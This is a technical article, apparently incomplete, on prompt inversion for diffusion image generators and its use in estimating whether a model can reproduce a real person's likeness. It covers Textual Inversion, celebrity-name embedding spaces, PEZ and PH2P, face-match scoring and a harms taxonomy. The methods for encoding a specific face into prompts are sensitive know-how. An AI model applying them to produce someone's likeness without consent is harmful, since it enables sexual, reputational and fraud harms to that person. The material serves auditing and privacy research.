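# Prompt inversion for text-to-image diffusion models and its use in estimating likeness-generation risk

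## How a text-to-image model reads a prompt, and what a likeness is

Text-to-image models generate pictures from written descriptions, or prompts. Prompt inversion starts from a picture and searches for the text, or for numbers that stand in for text, that makes a given model reproduce that picture. The original motive was to reduce the trial and error of writing a good prompt by hand. The same search is also relevant to privacy, because a person may want to know whether a model can draw them, and an auditor may need to know this for thousands of people.

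A model will draw a face for almost any name, so the obvious test, typing in a person's name and looking at the result, is less conclusive than it seems. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with pairs of similar names. "Jodie Foster" produces the actress, while the invented "Jolie Fuster" produces a plausible stranger whose looks reflect the name's associations. The paper uses the term "identity memorisation" for cases where the model has learned a particular real face. Telling a learned face from an invented one has usually required reference photographs, the training data or the model's weights, which outsiders often lack. Prompt inversion needs a photograph but no name, which could matter for someone whose pictures were used in training without a name attached. How much a successful inversion proves depends on how the prompt affects the picture.

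### From prompt to picture

Suppose a user types "a photo of Jodie Foster on a beach" into version 1 of Stable Diffusion, an openly released generator. Its design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its index in a fixed vocabulary of about 49,000 entries. A lookup table then maps each index to a token embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. The words have not yet influenced one another, so "Foster" has the same vector whatever comes before it.

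The text encoder, a transformer network, adds information about word order and mixes the vectors, so that the vector at the surname's position also reflects the first name. The encoder output is 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, with padding where the prompt is short. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the encoder stays fixed while the image network trains, and the image network receives the whole sequence of vectors rather than a single average.

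The image network works on a compressed picture, called a latent. An autoencoder shrinks an image of 512 by 512 pixels to a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each, which is 1/48 as many numbers as the original. Generation begins with a latent of random noise. A U-Net, a type of convolutional network, predicts the noise in the latent, and a sampler removes part of it. These two steps repeat, typically a few dozen times. A decoder then turns the clean latent into pixels in one pass. The same prompt with different starting noise gives a different picture.

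The prompt enters at every one of these steps, through a mechanism called cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from locations in the latent, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the encoder output, and $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. For each location, the model compares the query with the key at every prompt position and takes a weighted average of the values, with most weight on the positions that match best. The patch of latent that is turning into a face can therefore draw heavily on the vectors at the name's positions. The U-Net receives only vectors, not words, so it will accept any 77 vectors of the right length, whether or not a sentence produced them. Much of prompt inversion exploits this.

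### The diffusion loss

Rombach and colleagues train the network by minimising the diffusion loss, the error it makes when predicting the noise in a noised picture:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,y,\,\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1),\,t}\left[\;\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau_\theta(y))\rVert_2^2\;\right]$$

$x$ is a picture, $\mathcal{E}(x)$ is its latent, $y$ is the prompt, $\tau_\theta(y)$ is the encoder output, and $\epsilon$ is noise drawn from a normal distribution. The timestep $t$ sets how much noise is added. The noised latent is $z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,\mathcal{E}(x)+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. The U-Net $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, estimates $\epsilon$. The squared norm $\|\cdot\|^2$ sums the squared errors over all entries of the latent, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over pictures, prompts, noise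 draws and timesteps.

Training lowers this loss by changing $\theta$, but inversion can use the same formula to find a prompt. In *Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting*, Mahajan, Rahman and colleagues (2023) freeze the weights, set $x$ to the target picture, and search for the prompt that minimizes the loss. A low loss means that the prompt helps the network predict noise in this particular photograph. The sum runs over the entire latent, including the jacket and wallpaper, so a prompt may lower the loss substantially without capturing who is in the picture.

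### Where a search can act

A search can change the tokens, the token embeddings or the encoder output. Choosing tokens yields a hard prompt, which consists of real vocabulary entries that anyone can type. The options are discrete, and eight tokens allow more than $10^{37}$ combinations. Adjusting the token embeddings, as Textual Inversion does, yields a soft prompt, whose vectors need not match any word. Adjusting the encoder output bypasses the text encoder and whatever it learned about language.

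A search has more numbers to adjust at later stages of this process. A single token embedding has 768, while the full encoder output has 59,136, more than three times the 16,384 in the image's latent. This does not prove that a search could encode an arbitrary face in those vectors, but it is a reason to treat success with freely adjusted vectors as weaker evidence about the model than success with a few typed words. Adjusting vectors also normally requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and its gradients, which indicate how to change each number to lower the loss. A black-box user can only submit inputs and see the resulting images.

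Latent inversion, unlike prompt inversion, keeps the prompt fixed and searches for the starting noise from which the model regenerates a given picture. That noise has as many numbers as the latent, so it can encode a photograph's layout and details by itself. Recovering someone's portrait this way therefore gives very little evidence about whether any prompt would produce that person's likeness.

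Later open models follow the same general plan with different components. Stable Diffusion 3, described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), combines three text encoders. Two are versions of CLIP, the type of encoder that version 1 uses, and the third is T5, a Google language model trained on text alone. Together they produce a sequence of 154 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, roughly ten times the size of version 1's, plus one summary vector. A transformer replaces the U-Net and lets text and image vectors update each other. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has the same encoders and a revised transformer, as *oboro* (2025) describes. Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 in August 2024. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025), an unofficial reconstruction from the source code, reports that in FLUX.1, T5 supplies the vectors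 for individual tokens and CLIP contributes only a summary of the whole prompt.

These models also learn to predict a velocity, the straight-line direction from noise to picture, instead of the noise. An inversion can minimise the error in that prediction just as well. The text encoders complicate inversion more. CLIP and T5 split text with different vocabularies, so a hard prompt has to work through both, and vectors tuned for one model family do not fit another.

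### Similar content and the same face

Once a search returns a prompt, somebody has to judge the pictures it produces. A common yardstick is CLIP similarity. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and training pushes the vectors of a true pair together and those of mismatched pairs apart. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

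$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP similarity is this number for an image and a text, or for two images.

Such training rewards features that help match pictures with captions, which are mostly the objects, the setting and the style. The exact spacing of a stranger's eyes hardly ever helps. Famous people are a partial exception. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP picked the right name for 59.2% of celebrity photographs when choosing from 100 names, and for 43.3% when choosing from 1,000. CLIP therefore carries some information about identity, but it is a poor measure of it. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (Kilrain, Carlyn and colleagues, 2025) describes a generated zebra that had an almost perfect CLIP similarity to its reference photograph because the layout and background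 matched, although it had lost the stripes that distinguished the individual.

For people, a face-recognition network such as ArcFace is the better tool. It is trained only on face images, to tell individuals apart. Software finds and aligns the face in each picture, the network encodes each face as a vector, and the cosine similarity of the two vectors is the face-match score. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) compared ArcFace with CLIP on photographs of 50,000 people. With both networks set to the same low rate of falsely matching different people, ArcFace recognised about 99% of same-person pairs and CLIP about 31%. On another dataset, CLIP improved when the crop included hair, shoulders and background, while ArcFace did far worse with the widest crop, so CLIP seems to rely on surroundings that an identity test should ignore.

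A face-match score can only be interpreted against a threshold, above which two faces count as the same person. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that pass the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that fail it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. A matching score can be lower than readers used to CLIP similarities would expect. In one example from Sony and colleagues, a score of 0.3021 counts as a match under the face matcher AdaFace. In recent tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the leading algorithm missed only 0.07% of same-person pairs of visa-style photographs at a false match rate of 0.01%.

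Those rates describe photographs of real people, whereas an inversion produces generated images. It may generate thousands of faces and keep the best. At a false match rate of 0.01%, 10,000 faces of random strangers would yield one match on average by chance. An inversion would probably yield more, because its search pushes towards the target.

### What counts as a likeness

A likeness depends on whether people recognise the person shown, whereas a face matcher only compares faces. In *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) trace the idea of likeness through more than a century of court cases, beginning with an 1858 French ruling against unauthorised drawings of an actress on her deathbed. They conclude that the consensus of viewers, rather than any single objective trait, determines whether an image is a likeness. Under their definition, an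 image is a likeness if it identifies somebody well enough that people who see it may be unsure whether it really shows that person. In one case, a man sued the rapper Cardi B over album art that showed his back tattoos on a model whose face was out of view, so a face matcher would have had no face to compare. The court treated whether the man was sufficiently identifiable as a question for the jury.

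For testing a model, the useful core of the definition is that a likeness is a depiction in which viewers can recognise a particular real person, including in a new scene. Current generators can create new scenes, whereas earlier deepfake tools mostly warped or swapped faces in existing footage. New scenes also help distinguish the ability to depict a person from the ability to reproduce a photograph. CompVis acknowledge that Stable Diffusion version 1 memorised some images that appear repeatedly in its training data. A model could reproduce one famous portrait and still be unable to draw its subject in profile on a bicycle.

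A face-match score can hide this difference. *Meta-LoRA* (2025), a method for teaching a generator a new face, points out that scores rise artificially when the generated picture repeats the pose or gaze of the reference photograph. It therefore leaves that photograph out and averages the score over other real pictures of the same person. Faces generated by *AnyPhoto* (2026), which makes group portraits from reference photographs, scored 0.587 against the reference and 0.424 against another picture of the same person. In prompt inversion, the target photograph serves as the reference, so a high score against the target alone may reflect a good copy of one picture.

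### The harms, and who can prevent them

Bariach and colleagues sort the harms of likeness generation into seven categories, drawing mainly on the literature about deepfakes.

| Harm | What it involves | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Reputational | Defaming or humiliating images, with possible financial and political damage | Distribution |
| Sexual | Sexualised images without consent | Generation and distribution |
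| Child sexual abuse imagery | Any such image | Generation itself |
| Security | Extortion, blackmail, fraud, cyberbullying | Distribution |
| Representational | Images that misrepresent a person's features or culture | Can arise on generation |
| Misinformation and truth degradation | False events, and growing doubt about real pictures | Distribution |
| Illocutionary | People have to deny things they never did, or withdraw from life online | In the wake of other harms, or from fear of them |

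Who can help depends on the last column. A social media platform can stop a fake arrest photograph from spreading, but if the harm is complete once the picture exists, only those who build or run the model can prevent it.

Bariach and colleagues also ask where the likeness came from. They call a model indexically sufficient if it can produce a person's likeness from prior knowledge of that person, which usually means that a user can prompt for it. A model may lack this capacity until somebody adds a small set of extra weights trained on the person's photographs. A "nudify" app does not need this capacity, because the user's photograph supplies the face. Prompt inversion is hard to classify because it is meant to find out what the model already contains, but it also starts from a photograph, and a search with enough freedom may encode the face from that photograph in the prompt.

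If a model has learned the person's likeness, its developer may try concept erasure, which means changing the trained model so that it no longer generates a chosen person, style or object. Inversion is one way to check whether the changed model can still generate the person.

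## Optimising an embedding: soft prompts

The standard way to find a soft prompt is Textual Inversion, which Gal, Alaluf and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022). They wanted to let users ask for pictures of their own cat or teapot, which no existing word identifies. The method adds one word to a model's vocabulary and learns that word's vector from three to five photographs. Most later work on soft prompts shares this goal, known as personalisation, so its tests measure how useful a vector is for making new pictures, not what the model had already learned.

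### Learning one new word

The search begins with a placeholder token, written $S_*$. Its vector starts as a copy of the token embedding of an ordinary word for the subject, such as "cat". The program then repeats four steps:

1. It picks one of the photographs and adds a random amount of noise to its latent.
2. It puts the placeholder into a neutral sentence, such as "A photo of $S_*$" or "A rendition of $S_*$".
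3. It runs the sentence and the noised latent through the model, which predicts the noise.
4. It works out how the prediction error would change with each number in the placeholder's vector, and shifts those numbers slightly to lower the error.

The text encoder and the image network stay frozen throughout. The finished vector is

$$v_*=\arg\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\;\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau_\theta(y;v))\rVert_2^2\;\right]$$

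where $x$ ranges over the few photographs, $y$ over the neutral sentences, and $v$ is the placeholder's vector inside the sentence. This is the diffusion loss again, with $v$ as the only unknown. Using several photographs with different backgrounds and poses favours a vector that captures what they share. With a single photograph, nothing in the formula separates a person from the jacket they are wearing.

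Gal and colleagues ran 5,000 optimisation steps per subject, which took about two hours, on a model from the same research line as Stable Diffusion. The finished vector can be used in a prompt like any other word. A user can ask for "an oil painting of a $S_*$", put the subject on a beach, or combine two learned words, although the model struggled to place two learned subjects side by side. A vector can also represent an artist's style. Gal and colleagues also learned a replacement for "doctor" from a small, diverse set of pictures, and it produced a wider range of people than the original word.

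### Leaving more of the prompt free

A single vector has limited capacity to represent everything that distinguishes one subject from another, so an obvious extension is to learn several. Gal and colleagues tried learning two and three placeholders, either together or one after another. They also tried a shared placeholder plus a separate one for each photograph, hoping that the separate ones would capture backgrounds and other incidental details. The single vector reproduced the subjects about as well as these variants and was considerably easier to use in new prompts.

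In *P+*, Voynov, Chu and colleagues (2023) kept one placeholder but gave it a different vector for each layer of the image network that receives the prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 of these cross-attention layers, which normally all receive the same text. The layers that work on a coarse grid determined the object, and those that work on a fine grid determined its colour. Sending "green lizard" to the coarse layers and "red cube" to the fine ones produced a red lizard, and swapping the prompts produced a green cube. Separate vectors can therefore describe shape and appearance separately. The search needed 500 steps, compared with 5,000 in their runs of Textual Inversion.

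Voynov and colleagues reported that P+ reproduced subjects more precisely than Textual Inversion, with no noticeable loss of flexibility. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) later tested four variants on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*. P+ followed prompts best on both models, but its images resembled the subject least, with a similarity of 0.273 on version 1.5 against 0.340 to 0.418 for the others. The comparison included Kim and colleagues' own method and left out plain Textual Inversion, so it does not refute the original claim, but it does suggest that optimising more vectors does not guarantee a closer resemblance.

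All these methods pass their vectors through the text encoder. MagicNaming instead inserts eight vectors of 2,048 numbers each directly into the encoder output of SDXL, a larger successor to the first Stable Diffusion models. It uses a trained network to predict those vectors from a photograph rather than searching for them by gradient descent. A gradient search over the entire encoder output would have even more freedom.

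### Reproducing the subject and following the prompt

A soft prompt should reproduce the subject (fidelity) and let the rest of the prompt control the scene (editability), but these goals conflict. Gal and colleagues measured fidelity by generating 64 pictures from "A photo of $S_*$" and computing their CLIP similarity to photographs of the subject. They measured editability by requesting new settings and styles, such as the subject on the moon, and comparing the pictures with the request text.

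Vectors far from those of real words captured more detail of the subject than vectors close to them, but they responded less to the rest of the prompt, which made the subject harder to place in new scenes. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each step in the search, shifted the balance between detail and response to the prompt. People's rankings of the pictures showed the same trade-off, with 600 responses on each of the two qualities.

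Part of the reason is that the vector is optimised only to reproduce the photographs in bland sentences, never alongside words like "on the moon". Kim and colleagues found that the vector's length is another cause. The token embeddings of real words have a length of about 0.4, whereas Textual Inversion often produces vectors longer than 20.

Such a long vector causes trouble inside the text encoder. The encoder adds a position vector $p$ to each token embedding, to mark its place in the sentence, and then rescales the sum to a standard size. If the embedding has length $m$ and direction $v$, the effect of the position shrinks in proportion to $1/m$:

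$$\lVert \text{Norm}(mv+p)-\text{Norm}(mv)\rVert = O\!\left(\frac{\lVert p\rVert}{m}\right)$$

Kim and colleagues trained a small classifier to recover a token's position after this step. It was always right for ordinary words and almost always wrong for Textual Inversion vectors. The learned word also takes in little information from the words around it, because each later layer adds an update of limited size, which can turn a short vector a long way but barely changes the direction of a long one. If the learned word stands for a particular dog, a prompt for a painting of that dog in a santa hat may produce the dog without the hat or the background.

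Directional Textual Inversion addresses this by fixing the embedding's length at the vocabulary's average and searching only for a direction, with a gentle pull towards an ordinary word for the subject. A stronger pull improves the match to the prompt but reduces similarity to the subject. On SDXL, subject similarity was 0.507 and prompt match was 0.436 with no pull, compared with 0.450 and 0.522 at the recommended strength, and 0.278 and 0.688 at five times that strength.

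Some of the conflict may be avoidable. Kim and colleagues also tested SANA 1.5, a newer generator that uses Google's Gemma language model as its text encoder. On SANA, their method nearly matched Textual Inversion on subject similarity (0.479 against 0.480) and raised the prompt match from 0.621 to 0.744. On SDXL, using their method instead of Textual Inversion lowered subject similarity from 0.561 to 0.450. They measured subject similarity with DINOv2, an image network, and prompt match with SigLIP, a more recent variant of CLIP. The test subjects were mostly objects and animals, so the scores do not show how well either method captures a human face.

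### Celebrity names as a space of faces

If vectors near real words are easier to use, a search for a face might work better near real names. *Inserting Anybody in Diffusion Models via Celeb Basis* (2023) developed this idea. The researchers collected about 1,500 celebrity names from Wikipedia and kept those of the 691 people Stable Diffusion could draw consistently, both alone and with other celebrities. When they blended the token embeddings of two names, the model still drew a human face, and it could show the blended person acting and interacting with others in a scene, as it could with a celebrity.

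Celeb Basis turns this observation into a coordinate system. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the directions along which the names' vectors differ most. A new person then receives a first-name vector and a surname vector:

$$\hat v_k=\bar C_k+\sum_{i=1}^{512}\alpha_k^i\,b_k^i,\qquad k=1,2$$

Here $\bar C_k$ is the average celebrity vector for that part of the name, the $b_k^i$ are the directions, and the $\alpha_k^i$, 1,024 in total, are the weights that specify the new person. A face-recognition network encodes one photograph of the person, and a small trainable layer converts the encoding into the weights. Training updates only that layer, again with the diffusion loss.

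Keeping the learned vectors within the name space reduces resemblance somewhat. When the researchers removed the basis and learned the vectors directly from the face encoding, the face-match score rose from 0.219 to 0.253, but the prompt-match score fell from 0.223 to 0.139. *StableIdentity* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) shows a similar trade-off with a different constraint, which adjusts each learned vector to have the average and spread of the embeddings of 326 celebrity names. Without this adjustment, face similarity rose from 37.12% to 47.81%, but the images followed the prompts less well and tended to show frontal faces.

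Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MagicNaming*, extended the idea to the encoder output. They assembled 810,000 pictures of 42,000 celebrities, recorded the text encoder's output for each name, and trained a network to predict that output from a photograph. The predicted "name" goes in front of the vectors for the rest of the prompt. They noticed that famous test subjects inflated the results, because the generator could already produce their likenesses, so they tested the method on 20 people whom SDXL could not draw consistently from their names.

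Similarity to the reference photograph was 0.4008 on prompts that asked for full scenes. On prompts that changed the person's expression, Zhao and colleagues also report an identity consistency of 0.5624 among generated pictures, compared with 0.3365 for SDXL with typed names. The consistency figure is hard to interpret because, by their description, they compared each picture with one drawn at random from the other 999, which covered all 20 people, so most pairs would have shown two different people. Even a sound measure of consistency would not show that the pictures resemble the person, since a vector could produce the same wrong face every time.

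The name space lets a model generate a fairly stable face for someone who is not famous, even if it has not learned the person or their name. The model has learned how human faces vary, and celebrity names show which vectors select a single face. Alper and colleagues found that faces generated from names the model has not learned tend to vary more between pictures than faces from names it has learned. An optimised vector can remove much of this variation for a stranger. Stability is therefore a useful sign of identity memorisation when someone types a name, but a poor one when a search has chosen the vector. A vector that gives a consistent face may still miss the features by which others would recognise the stranger.

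### How well soft prompts capture faces

Gal and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their method did not preserve identity well enough to raise concern about forged pictures of private individuals. They had no face-match scores to support this, but later tests produced some. Wang and colleagues took one photograph each of 70 non-celebrities from FFHQ, a public collection of portraits. They applied seven methods to Stable Diffusion models, using version 2.1 for Textual Inversion, and generated pictures from 40 prompts covering actions, accessories, expressions and backgrounds. They then used ArcFace to compare the generated faces with the real ones.

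| Method | How the face enters the model | Face similarity (%) | Match to prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableIdentity | Two word vectors adjusted to resemble celebrity names | 37.12 | 29.03 |
| FastComposer | Image encoder trained together with the U-Net | 36.91 | 28.87 |
| DreamBooth | Model weights retrained on the person | 35.80 | 28.91 |
| Textual Inversion | Freely optimised word vector | 31.30 | 28.23 |
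| Celeb Basis | Weighted mix of celebrity-name directions | 25.55 | 27.84 |
| IP-Adapter | Image encoder feeding added attention layers | 21.73 | 23.67 |
| ELITE | Image encoder feeding the attention layers | 12.58 | 26.43 |

The 31.30% for Textual Inversion is an average cosine similarity of 0.313, not the share of pictures that were recognisable. Wang and colleagues set no matching threshold, so the table does not show how many pictures would count as a match, or how often a stranger's face would pass. They also gave Textual Inversion one photograph, although Gal and colleagues designed it for three to five. The test set apparently contained one picture per person, so the generated faces were probably scored against the same photograph used in the search, which favours copying.

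Ranking the methods by CLIP similarity to the photographs would have given a quite different order. IP-Adapter had the highest similarity, at 85.14%, and Textual Inversion the lowest, at 61.30%, although Textual Inversion scored better on the face itself.

Other tests gave the same methods very different scores. All three tests below used one photograph per person and an ArcFace comparison:

| Test | Faces | Textual Inversion | Celeb Basis | DreamBooth |
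|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inserting Anybody in Diffusion Models via Celeb Basis* | Synthetic faces | 0.296 | 0.207 | 0.051 |
| Wang and colleagues | 70 people who are not celebrities | 0.313 | 0.256 | 0.358 |
| Jin, Kim and Lee (2025), in *ID-EA* | 50 celebrity portraits | 0.653 | 0.669 | 0.552 |

Textual Inversion scored more than twice as high in the 2025 test as in the 2024 one, though both used Stable Diffusion 2.1. Jin and colleagues tested celebrities, whom the model may already have been able to depict, and Zhao and colleagues' experience suggests that this could raise the scores. The tests also used different prompts, and Jin and colleagues found that Textual Inversion overfitted the input picture and often failed to put the person in a new scene. Their own method scored 0.676, but it retrains part of the image network, so that score does not reflect the effect of a soft prompt alone.

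Even the ranking of the methods varies between tests. Textual Inversion beat Celeb Basis in two of these tests and narrowly lost in the third. *Cross Initialization for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reported that a variant that starts the search from the text encoder's output had better identity and prompt scores than either method.

Human ratings can rank methods differently from face-match scores, which is another reason for caution. In the Celeb Basis experiments, Textual Inversion had the highest face-match score of four methods, but 100 participants gave it the lowest rating for identity, 2.55 out of 5. Celeb Basis received the highest, 3.37. The participants also rated Textual Inversion lowest for picture quality, which may have affected how they judged the face.

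These results come mostly from older models. Jin and colleagues published in 2025 but used Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the newer tests by Kim and colleagues focus on objects and animals. *Gen-AFFECT* (2025), which presents a method for generating facial expressions, describes both Textual Inversion and DreamBooth as failing to preserve identity in faces, though this is a comment on earlier work, not a new measurement. Recent face methods often give the model information from the photograph in a second way. *Training for Identity, Inference for Controllability* (2025), for example, combines a text embedding with an adapter, an extra component that feeds facial features into the image network, so its results cannot show how much of a face a soft prompt could capture by itself.

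### Why the vectors are unreadable and hard to transfer

The diffusion loss does not keep a vector close to a word. Real tokens occupy only scattered points in the vector space, and the search can stop between or beyond them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, note that optimised embeddings often lie in regions that match no valid token. In the vectors that Wang and colleagues examined, individual values ranged from about −0.06 to 0.06 for celebrity names and from −0.90 to 0.76 for Textual Inversion.

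Looking up the word nearest to a learned vector is not a reliable way to translate it either. Kim and colleagues showed that the nearest word depends on how one measures distance, even for a real word. The nearest neighbours of "apple" by direction include "apples", "fruit" and "peach", but by straight-line distance they are mostly meaningless fragments whose vectors have a similar length. A learned vector can also drift in direction, as when the vector for a particular cat moved away from "cat" and "kitten". Someone who inspects such a vector therefore cannot tell whether it describes a face, a hairstyle or the lighting in one photograph.

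The same lack of constraint ties a vector to its text encoder. Each encoder learns its own embedding space during training, so the same numbers have different meanings in different encoders, even when the vectors are of equal length. Often the vector cannot be used in another encoder at all because the lengths differ. A token embedding has 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1 and 1,024 in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

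Transfer is much easier between models that share an encoder. Gal and colleagues used their vectors in an image-editing system built on the same base model, and Zhao and colleagues used their predicted names in a version of SDXL specialised for artistic styles. Wang and colleagues inserted faces learned with Stable Diffusion 2.1 into a video generator and a system for making 3D heads. Both systems kept the original text encoder and needed no further training for the new person. The evidence for these transfers is example pictures, not face-match scores. The systems also had closely related image networks, so a shared encoder may be necessary but not sufficient.

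## Recovering words with gradients

The search space for hard prompts is much smaller than for soft prompts. Eight tokens hold at most about 125 bits of information, whereas eight free vectors in Stable Diffusion 1 consist of 6,144 adjustable numbers. Finding the right tokens is still difficult.

### Why the search is hard

Gradient descent works by making many small changes, each of which lowers the error a little. A prompt does not allow small changes, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "fox". Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, write the problem as

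$$\min_{X\in\{0,1\}^{s\times |V|}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(XE),\,Y\big)\quad\text{with exactly one 1 in each row of } X$$

Here $Y$ is the target image, $\mathcal{M}$ is the generator, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the generated image is from the target. The matrix $X$ has a row for each of the $s$ positions in the prompt and a column for each of the $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary. The 1 in each row marks the chosen token, and multiplying the row by the embedding table $E$ gives that token's vector.

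Trying every prompt is hopeless, since each extra position multiplies the number of prompts by about 49,000.

One shortcut is to optimise a soft prompt, then replace each vector with the nearest real token. The resulting prompt usually works much worse than the soft prompt, because the nearest token can still be far away. Another shortcut is to replace each vector with the nearest token after every optimisation step. But if the steps are small, the nearest token is the one the search just left, so the prompt never changes.

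### Delayed projection

PEZ, which Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, solves this second problem by keeping two versions of the prompt. One consists of continuous vectors, $P$. The other, $P'$, consists of the real tokens nearest to them, and replacing $P$ with $P'$ is called projection. At each step, PEZ measures the error and its gradient at the real tokens but applies the change to the continuous vectors:

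$$P'=\text{Proj}_E(P),\qquad P\leftarrow P-\gamma\,\nabla_{P'}\mathcal{L}(P')$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. After the last step, PEZ projects once more and returns real tokens.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the vocabulary contained three words: "cat" at (0, 0), "fox" at (2, 0) and "owl" at (0, 2). The continuous vector is currently at (0.7, 0.2). The nearest word is "cat", so PEZ computes the gradient at (0, 0). If the gradient is (−4, −1) and the learning rate is 0.1, the update is

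$$(0.7,\,0.2)-0.1\times(-4,\,-1)=(1.1,\,0.3)$$

The new point is 1.14 from "cat" and 0.95 from "fox", so the next step tests "fox". A method that reset to the nearest token after each step would have moved from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0.1), where the nearest word is still "cat", then computed the same gradient and repeated the same failed move. In PEZ, small steps in one direction add up until another word is nearest. Wen and colleagues adapted the idea from work on neural networks whose weights can take only a few values. Those networks also train better with a continuous copy of the weights.

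PEZ does not run the image generator during the search. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=1-\cos\big(f(P'),\,g(x)\big)$$

where $f$ is CLIP's text encoder, $g$ is its image encoder and $x$ is the target image. Wen and colleagues used a version of CLIP that shares its text encoder with Stable Diffusion 2, and ran 3,000 steps. They then generated pictures from the recovered prompts and compared them with the targets, using a larger CLIP network that had played no part in the search.

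With eight tokens, the average similarity was 0.697 for web images from LAION and 0.674 for everyday photographs from COCO. Eight soft vectors optimised against the same CLIP loss reached only 0.408 and 0.420. One likely reason is that CLIP similarity depends on a single summary vector, whereas the generator uses the whole sequence, so an unconstrained search can find vectors that score well on CLIP but give the generator little useful information. Restricting the search to real tokens seems to prevent some of this mismatch.

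Longer prompts lowered the CLIP loss further, but beyond about 16 tokens the generated pictures stopped improving because the extra tokens overfit the prompt to CLIP.

The test also included 100 celebrity portraits, on which PEZ had its lowest score, 0.602. CLIP Interrogator, a tool that combines an automatic caption with stock phrases, scored lower, at 0.558. Wen and colleagues attribute the gap to the tool's phrase list, which has few words about human faces. They did not use a face matcher, so the scores do not show whether any of the generated pictures resembled the celebrities.

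Gradients can also guide a search by ranking replacements for one token at a time. Greedy Coordinate Gradients (GCG), a method devised for attacks on language models, uses the gradient to pick promising replacements, tests a batch of them exactly and keeps the best. Williams and colleagues compared it with PEZ on Stable Diffusion 2.1. GCG came close to its best prompt within about 25 steps and then barely improved, and it did no better overall than trying replacements at random. PEZ started more slowly but eventually found prompts whose images were closer than GCG's to those of the original prompts. Williams and colleagues leave open why the gradient helped GCG so little. One possible reason is that a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a whole token is a large one.

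### Using the generator's own loss

CLIP is only a stand-in for the generator. Mahajan and colleagues' PH2P uses the diffusion loss instead. It keeps PEZ's delayed projection but changes the optimiser and the range of timesteps.

The optimiser matters because the gradient passes back through the U-Net and then the text encoder, and can become very small on the way. PH2P uses L-BFGS, which compares recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing and adjusts the direction and size of its steps accordingly.

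Mahajan and colleagues chose the timesteps based on an experiment with a generated picture of a snowy cabin in a Disney style. They measured the picture's diffusion loss with its original prompt and with unrelated prompts, such as "Two dogs playing". Up to about timestep 400 of 1,000, the unrelated prompts gave almost the same loss as the original. The losses diverged only at higher timesteps, where the picture contains more noise.

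This happens because a lightly noised picture still shows its subject. The network can separate the cabin from the noise without using the text. When noise covers nearly everything, the prompt becomes the main clue to the picture's content. Generation starts from heavy noise, so the prompt has most of its influence while the model is settling the subject and layout, and little while it is adding fine texture.

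PH2P therefore draws its timesteps only from 500 upwards. When Mahajan and colleagues extended the range to lower timesteps, where the pictures are less noisy, the recovered prompts gained no information about the content and sometimes included special characters. The restriction also strengthens the gradients, because the loss is larger at the higher timesteps. It may be less suitable for portraits, because faces differ partly in fine detail.

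The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 500 images, with five random seeds. The CLIP similarity between generated and target images was 0.77 for PH2P and 0.72 for PEZ on COCO, and 0.77 and 0.70 respectively on SUN, a collection of scenes. PH2P scored higher on both datasets even though PEZ is the method that optimises for CLIP.

Switching to the diffusion loss was not enough to produce this gain. When PH2P used Adam, a standard gradient optimiser, its score on COCO fell to 0.65, well below PEZ's. When it used L-BFGS with all the timesteps, it matched PEZ's score of 0.72.

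The recovered prompts are lists of mostly relevant words. PH2P returned "alps tux beautiful skiing else" for a skiing picture and "pressed shops converted volkswagen rat headlights" for a picture of a Volkswagen. For the same car, PEZ returned "visited retro vw ptic unpopular beetle". PH2P's output contains fewer word fragments, but neither method produces anything like a sentence.

Using the generator is slow. Liu and colleagues measured an inversion time of 191 seconds for PEZ and 35,293 seconds, or almost ten hours, for PH2P. An auditor checking thousands of people would find it hard to justify that much time for each photograph. Williams and colleagues also doubt that the diffusion loss is a stable guide, because the same prompt can lead to quite different pictures when there is a lot of noise. They prefer CLIP because it always gives the same score for the same prompt and image.

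### Optimising first and finding words afterwards

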